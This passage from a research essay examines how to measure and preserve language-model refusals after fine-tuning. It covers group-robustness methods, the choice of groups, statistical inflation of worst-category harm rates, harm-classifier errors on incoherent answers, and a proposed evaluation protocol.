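The waterbirds that the simple classifier labels as landbirds, for example, should mostly be those photographed on land. Worst-group accuracy was 86.1% on Waterbirds and 86.5% on CelebA. Compared with Just Train Twice with labels, this was about the same on Waterbirds and 5 points higher on CelebA. A version for refusals could test the model on harmful prompts that a simple classifier would answer and harmless ones that it would refuse. Like an early error set, this test would probably miss refusals that are easy to learn but easy to lose later.

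Tsirigotis and colleagues also trained models to recognise the shape of coloured objects, with each shape appearing in only half of the colours in both the training and validation data. When tested on all combinations of shape and colour, group DRO scored 46.0%, Just Train Twice 48.9% and ERM 47.7%. Their method scored 80.5%, a result they credit to pretraining. Reweighting likewise can't help with a kind of harmful request that is absent from the safety data.

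More recent results are promising but depend on convenient data:

- *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence* blurs each training photograph and flags it if the fully trained model changes its answer. This avoids having to pick a stopping point. The gain on Waterbirds described earlier came without any labels, but the paper did not test other amounts of blur, and a developer would need some equivalent of blurring for prompts.
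- Jo and colleagues scored 89.3% on Waterbirds without group labels, compared with 90.9% with them. They point out that the groups in this validation set are fairly balanced, which probably helped. That balance is itself a form of group information.
- *SAGE* (2026) uses generated images as the balanced data for retraining a last layer. It scored up to 88.6% on Waterbirds, against 89.7% with hand-labelled data, and up to 82.6% on CelebA, against 62.8%. The CelebA comparison flatters the generated images, because the experiment left out the repeated sampling that normally makes the hand-labelled version more stable.

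Inferred groups can also lead to a poor choice of model. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) found that validation accuracy across groups often predicted test results poorly. In one case, errors in the inferred groups led to choosing a model that generalised badly over a much better candidate, whereas true group labels led to a good choice.

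### When the chosen groups are the wrong ones

Using whichever groups show a gap in performance can fail, as Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025) show in *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation*. They built four data sets in which a misleading clue usually matched the correct answer, but more often in one half of the data than in the other. In the chest X-ray version, the model had to detect fluid around the lungs, the clue was a pacemaker, and the two halves were male and female patients. The clue matched the diagnosis in 95% of images for one sex and 80% for the other.

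Reweighting the sexes can't stop the pacemaker from being a clue to the diagnosis. Sex looked like the obvious grouping because an ordinary model was 11.6 points less accurate for one sex than for the other on validation data. But even if all the weight went to the sex with the weaker link between pacemaker and diagnosis, the two would still match 80% of the time. Grouping by pacemaker and diagnosis can bring this down to 50%, where the pacemaker is useless as a clue.

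Alloula and colleagues tried 15 groupings with group DRO and with equal sampling. The table shows some of the average results for the two halves of the data (the sexes, in the X-ray version) on test data where the clue no longer worked:

| Groups used in training | Accuracy in the worse half | Gap between the halves |
|---|---|---|
| None (ERM) | 70.5% | 6.4 points |
| Random | 69.3% | 7.5 points |
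| The two halves | 69.4% | 7.2 points |
| Clue and correct answer | 77.9% | 3.2 points |
| Clue, correct answer and half | 79.2% | 2.0 points |

Grouping by something other than the halves helped the worse half most. Grouping by the halves did not help, though a loss of about one point is within the variation between runs. Across four methods and four data sets, grouping by the halves reduced overall performance in 10 of 16 experiments. The results of Just Train Twice, which needs groups only for choosing settings, also depended on which groups the researchers used.

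The same thing could happen with refusals. Suppose indirect wording makes refusals fragile, and 30% of fraud prompts are indirect, compared with 10% in other categories. Fraud will look like the weakest category, but even training only on fraud prompts would raise the share of indirect prompts to just 30%. Grouping by wording could raise that share to half while keeping every topic in the training data.

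Alloula and colleagues also found that mislabelling up to 10% of the examples made little difference, and that splitting useful groups more finely did no harm. A developer who is unsure which feature matters can therefore combine several, as long as at least one is relevant. If none is, the researchers recommend not using these methods. Their experiments cover only misleading clues, which may not be what makes refusals fragile.

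### The worst of many noisy categories

A gap between categories may also be pure chance. Suppose a test has 20 harm categories with 25 prompts each, and the model's true rate of harmful answers is 5% in every category. The chance that a given category shows at least four harmful answers, or 16%, is only 3.4%. But the test has 20 categories, so the chance that at least one of them does is

$$1 - (1 - 0.034)^{20} \approx 0.50.$$

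Half of all such tests would therefore report a "worst group" with at least three times the average harm rate, even though no category is worse than any other. More prompts reduce the problem slowly:

| Prompts per category | Total prompts | Average harm rate in the worst of 20 categories |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 500 | 14% |
| 100 | 2,000 | 9% |
| 400 | 8,000 | 7% |

Dividing a test set into finer categories lets chance inflate the worst category's failure rate even more. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues, 2026) includes among its test sets SORRY-Bench, which has 440 prompts in 44 categories, or about ten in each. If the true failure rate were 5% in every category, the worst category would show 20% or more in 98% of tests and 30% or more in 40% of them. Readers of a table of refusal rates by category need to know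 how many prompts each rate is based on.

*De-biasing "bias" measurement* (2022) shows that many common measures of the gap between groups have this upward bias, even when the groups perform identically. *Artificial Intelligence/Operations Research Workshop 2 Report Out* (2023) adds that the size of the bias depends on the grouping, so comparing the gaps between topics with the gaps between languages can be unfair. It gives a correction for the variance between groups, which subtracts the part that sampling noise would produce:

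$$\hat{V} = \max\left(0,\; V_{\text{observed}} - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \hat{\sigma}_k^2\right).$$

$K$ is the number of groups and $\hat{\sigma}_k$ is the standard error of group $k$'s rate. In the example with 25 prompts per category, noise alone gives a variance of $0.05 \times 0.95 / 25 = 0.0019$, or a standard deviation of 4.4 percentage points. If the observed rates vary by about that much, the test gives no reason to think that any category's true rate differs from the others.

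Noise can also make useless training look effective. Suppose a developer picks the worst category in this example, trains the model further on it and retests that category with new prompts. Its measured harm rate would fall from about 14% to 5% on average even if the training did nothing, because the first figure was mostly bad luck. The developer can avoid this mistake by also giving the new prompts to a model without the extra training.

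The remedy is to identify the worst group on one set of prompts and measure it on another. *UNMASK* (2026) does this when searching for misleading patterns in text classifiers. It tests many candidate patterns on one part of the data, correcting for the number of tests, and keeps only those that are still significant on the other part. Zhang and colleagues warn that repeatedly picking the worst group from the same sample can cause overfitting. Their method adds random noise to each comparison to limit this.

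Confirming a single suspected category takes fewer prompts than searching through 20. With a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, it takes about 45 new prompts to distinguish a harm rate of 16% from a known rate of 5%, and about 185 to distinguish 10% from 5%. Showing that a new training method has cut a category's harm rate from 16% to 8% takes about 260 prompts for each model, though fewer may be enough if both models get the same prompts. Most categories in the refusal experiments described earlier had far fewer prompts.

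### Incoherent answers

The harm score can be wrong in ways that adding prompts doesn't fix. Vishnubhotla and colleagues fine-tuned four Llama and Qwen models of 1 to 8 billion parameters on five harmless data sets, then tested them on 1,840 harmful prompts from four sources. Two of the data sets taught the models to reply with a single letter or word, as in a multiple-choice exam, and some models then answered harmful requests the same way. A bare "C" in response to a request for malware is harmless, but Llama Guard, a widely used harm classifier, classified many such answers as unsafe.

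This probably explains some of the highest scores. Qwen-3-4B's harmful score rose from 27.0% to 48.7% after training on multiple-choice science questions, but fell to 8.5% after school maths. Qwen-3-8B's score rose from 6.8% to 35.8% after the multiple-choice questions, but it was 7.0% after maths. A defence that only kept the model writing full sentences could therefore seem to preserve its safety.

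Measured safety also depended on the prompts and the classifier. After training on maths, Llama-3.1-8B was safer than the original model on SORRY-Bench but less safe on another set of prompts. The rate of compliance, measured by a second classifier, was usually higher than the rate of unsafe responses measured by Llama Guard, because a model can answer a harmful request with safe information. For the smallest Llama model, the two measures often moved in opposite directions during training.

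Vishnubhotla and colleagues recommend always reporting perplexity, which measures how poorly another language model predicts a text and tends to be high for incoherent answers. They also suggest rewriting the harmful prompts in the format of the downstream task, which would better test a model that customers use only for multiple-choice questions.

### A test for refusals

None of the refusal experiments described earlier deals with all of these problems. The equal comparison outlined for balanced data and group DRO would be a good start, with these safeguards:

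1. Fix the categories, the number of prompts and the main comparison before training any model. Ten categories with 300 test prompts each would be enough to detect a halving from 16% to 8% in one category chosen beforehand. Use separate prompts for choosing settings and for finding the weakest category.
2. Set aside a second group of categories that plays no part in training or tuning. If the training groups are topics, these could be languages or styles of wording. They would show whether the method protects refusals nobody thought to name.
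3. Make most of the downstream tasks harmless. Repeat each run at least three times, and measure harm before and after, so that a safer start doesn't look like slower loss.
4. Report the harm rate for each category and for the worst tenth of prompts, because the average can hide a decline in the tail, as it did for Entesari and Fazlyab. Draw the same number of answers per prompt from every model.
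5. Measure over-refusal on harmless prompts that resemble those in each category. Extra training on fraud refusals might make a model too cautious about banking questions and nothing else.
6. Count incoherent answers separately from refusals and harmful answers, and report task accuracy. Have people check a sample of the judge's decisions in every category.

The number of answers per prompt matters in step 4 because the tail is biased upward, like the worst category. If every prompt has a 5% chance of a harmful answer and the model answers each one five times, about 23% of prompts will get at least one harmful answer. The 90th percentile of the measured harm rates would then be 20%, although every prompt's true rate is 5%.

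Comparing two training methods takes 360,000 answers, with five answers to each of 3,000 prompts, four downstream tasks and three runs per task. An automatic judge could grade that many, but people could not. A smaller laboratory could use only three or four broad categories with 300 prompts in each, and would learn more from them than from 40 categories with ten prompts each.
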